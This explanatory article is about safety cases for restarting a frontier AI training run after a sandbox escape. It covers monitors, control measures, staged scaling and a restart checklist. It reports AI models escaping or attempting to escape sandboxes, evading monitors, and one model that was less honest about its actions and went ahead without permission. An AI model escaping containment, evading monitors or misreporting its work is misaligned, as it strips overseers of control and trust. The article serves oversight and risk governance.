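| Claim | In this training run, the chance that an agent reaches the internet unnoticed in any month is below 0.1% |
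| Argument | An agent would have to escape the sandbox, and the monitor would also have to miss the escape. The two failures are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied |
| Evidence | Attacks by a red team suggest a 1% chance of an escape in a month. The monitor missed 5% of planted escapes |
| Result | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, which is within the limit |
| Defeater | An engineer objects that the sandbox and the monitor use the same login service, so an agent that took over the service could disable both |

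If staff estimate the chance of such a takeover at 0.5% a month, the total risk rises to about 0.55%, more than five times the limit. All the evidence in the original case was correct, but the argument failed because it relied on the two failures being independent. Further attacks on the sandbox alone would never have revealed that flaw.

The engineer only has to give a specific reason to doubt one step. They don't have to prove that the login service will fail, which is the kind of demand that defeated the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch. The author can then show that the reason is wrong, separate the two systems, reduce the activity (for example by running the model without tools), or ask someone with the authority to accept the extra risk to do so by name. The run stays stopped until one of these happens.

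Vaguer objections can be included too. If an experienced tester thinks a model's behaviour is "off", this can be treated as a doubt about the claim that the tests covered everything that matters. A sensible response would be to give the tester a few days and some computing power to investigate.

### What OpenAI now asks for

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully predict.

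The technical part begins with training. Staff should check the training data and adjust graders to penalise cheating. They should track how often models recognise tests, and set limits that block the run when exceeded. Automatic graders should not see the chain of thought, so that it stays useful to monitors. Developers should attack every service a model could reach during training, such as a store of saved web pages, and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. The Indian Express reported that versions of the model saved during training would carry out some of these attacks, after a check that they were safe to use.

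Under the guidelines described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people should review each safety case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each reviewer should be able to veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Dissents should take the form of a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine the run has gone badly and explain why.

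Staff should investigate any misalignment incident, find its root cause and publish a review. They should also be able to trace what a misaligned model has been used for. If it generated training data for other models or graded them, its faults may have spread to them. A developer that repairs the sandbox and restarts training but keeps the data the misaligned model generated could bring the problem back.

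thezvi thought the list would be a big improvement if OpenAI really did all of it, but didn't think it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the power to approve a run wasn't concentrated at one level of management. He also wanted an attempt to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. He is right about attempts, because a blocked escape shows that the model was looking for a way out, and a restart decision needs to take account of that.

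These guidelines cover only RL training. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI added that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The later reviews put more weight on alignment because the model has left the sandbox. OpenAI says these decisions "may" go to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, so neither group has to see every decision.

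After a review, a developer can also return a model to an earlier stage of training. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI withheld the model but hoped to use the same base model for more RL, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quoted. Reusing the base model seems reasonable if the faults came from later training. In its safety case for the new runs, OpenAI should explain why the faults won't return, which it would struggle to do well without knowing what caused them.

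### The academic case and its critics

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do this. "Develop" here includes training and applying safeguards, so the argument covers a decision to restart a training run. The paper also notes that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 and that engineers now use them for cars, healthcare and tall buildings. Safety cases suit fields where regulators can't write a rule for every design, because each developer has to argue that its own design is safe.

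Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, replied that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Most of the AI versions argue only that a finished model is safe to release, on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests helped to confirm those choices. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers leave out this work during design, they can't cite the success of safety cases in aviation as a reason to trust their own.

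They also found weak arguments. One published example cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but didn't explain why the evidence was enough. Without that explanation, readers have no stated reasoning to challenge with a defeater.

Their broader fear is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had argued that safety cases are bad for how developers think and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

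This critique also applies to restarts. A safety case based only on a red team's failure to find a way out has the same weakness as one based on release tests. Developers should also explain what engineers changed and why the next run won't reward a model for trying to escape. OpenAI's guidelines include questions about rewards, but OpenAI reviews training and the two kinds of deployment separately. Feakins and colleagues warn that dividing a safety case by stage can hide how one stage affects another.

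They also argue that a sound organisation matters more as models become more capable, because such models are harder to understand. They therefore disagree with a suggestion that a company's culture matters to a safety case only when its models are weak. The events of July support this argument. A case for restarting should therefore include evidence about the company, such as how long it took to stop in the last drill.

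Still, the comparison with aviation has limits. Engineers know a lot about how metal cracks, and can predict much of what an engine will do from its design. Nobody can do this for a large AI model, so the case for resuming will have to rely more on tests, at least for now.

### An author who wants a yes

The people who write a safety case usually want the run to go ahead, and this can turn out badly. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, and that about 40% of the hazards it listed were still open when the manufacturer presented the work as complete. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because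 it had flown for more than 30 years.

OpenAI's rule about performance reviews could give research leaders a reason to be careful if they have to answer for later failures. But if they are judged mainly on whether the safety case gets approved, they have a reason to avoid awkward questions. To discourage this, reviewers could give teams credit for finding reasons to doubt their own safety case.

Another option is to pay a separate team to write the case against restarting. Some AI researchers have proposed such "risk cases" to accompany safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This is a fair point about the idea's origin, but an opposing team could still be useful when the safety case's author stands to gain from approval.

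Outside assessors could do some of this work. OpenAI says outside assessments complement its safety cases, as thezvi noted, but its guidelines give the vetoes to its own executives. There is still no recognised standard for how good a developer's safety case has to be. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that capabilities had outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now appear during development. The institute wants to help establish good practice that could later become formal standards, but doesn't intend to impose requirements.

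### When a small run tells you little about a large one

Developers can make a restart less dangerous by beginning with small runs, as OpenAI did in August. But a larger run gives a model many more chances to find something rare.

Suppose a small run includes 100,000 tasks and no agent escapes. With 95% confidence, the true escape rate is below about 3 in 100,000. In a run of 10 million tasks, a rate just under that limit would still produce about 300 escapes. This assumes the model behaves the same way throughout, which it probably won't, because the purpose of the run is to make it more capable. One escape that earns a reward can also teach the model to try again.

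Growing in stages limits the damage. If each stage no more than triples the total number of tasks so far, a clean record of 100,000 tasks leads to a next stage of 200,000. By the same calculation, there could be up to about six escapes in that stage, instead of 300. Staff then look for escapes before starting the next stage. Growing from 100,000 tasks to 10 million this way takes five stages. The choice of tripling is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer should take smaller steps if the model is improving quickly or one escape could be disastrous.

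### A checklist for restarting

A developer could require all of the following before and during a restart:

1. Staff have reproduced the failure and shown what caused it. If they couldn't, they have written down why, and the model runs with much less access.
2. People who didn't build the remedy have tried to defeat it, with a time budget that they agreed beforehand.
3. Two teams have searched separately for similar weaknesses and estimated how many remain.
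4. An unannounced drill has shown that a stop order works on the systems that are about to restart.
5. The author of the safety case has answered every defeater, and the people who raised them have seen the answers.
6. The run starts small and grows in stages, and each stage needs a new review.
7. Written limits force a new halt without a meeting.
8. A named person signs.

A rule that halts a run after a single attempted escape may be unworkable. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. At that rate, there is a 78% chance of at least one attempt in 100 runs. It makes more sense to record every attempt, halt when the rate rises, and always halt after a successful escape. The figures below are illustrative.

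| What staff measure | What forces a new halt |
|---|---|
| Contact with a system outside the sandbox | Any success |
| Attempted escapes | A rate above twice that of the previous stage |
| Planted violations that the monitor catches | Testers can no longer show that it catches at least 95% |
| Time to stop the run in a drill | More than one minute |
| High-priority alerts | Nobody acknowledges one within 15 minutes |
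| New objections from staff | The author can't answer one within 48 hours |

The person who signs the permission to resume should not be responsible for the training schedule. If any risk remains that the safety case doesn't cover, the chief executive should sign as well, and the board should receive the document the same day. The permission should cover one model in one environment up to a stated size. If any of these changes, the permission ends and someone has to sign again.
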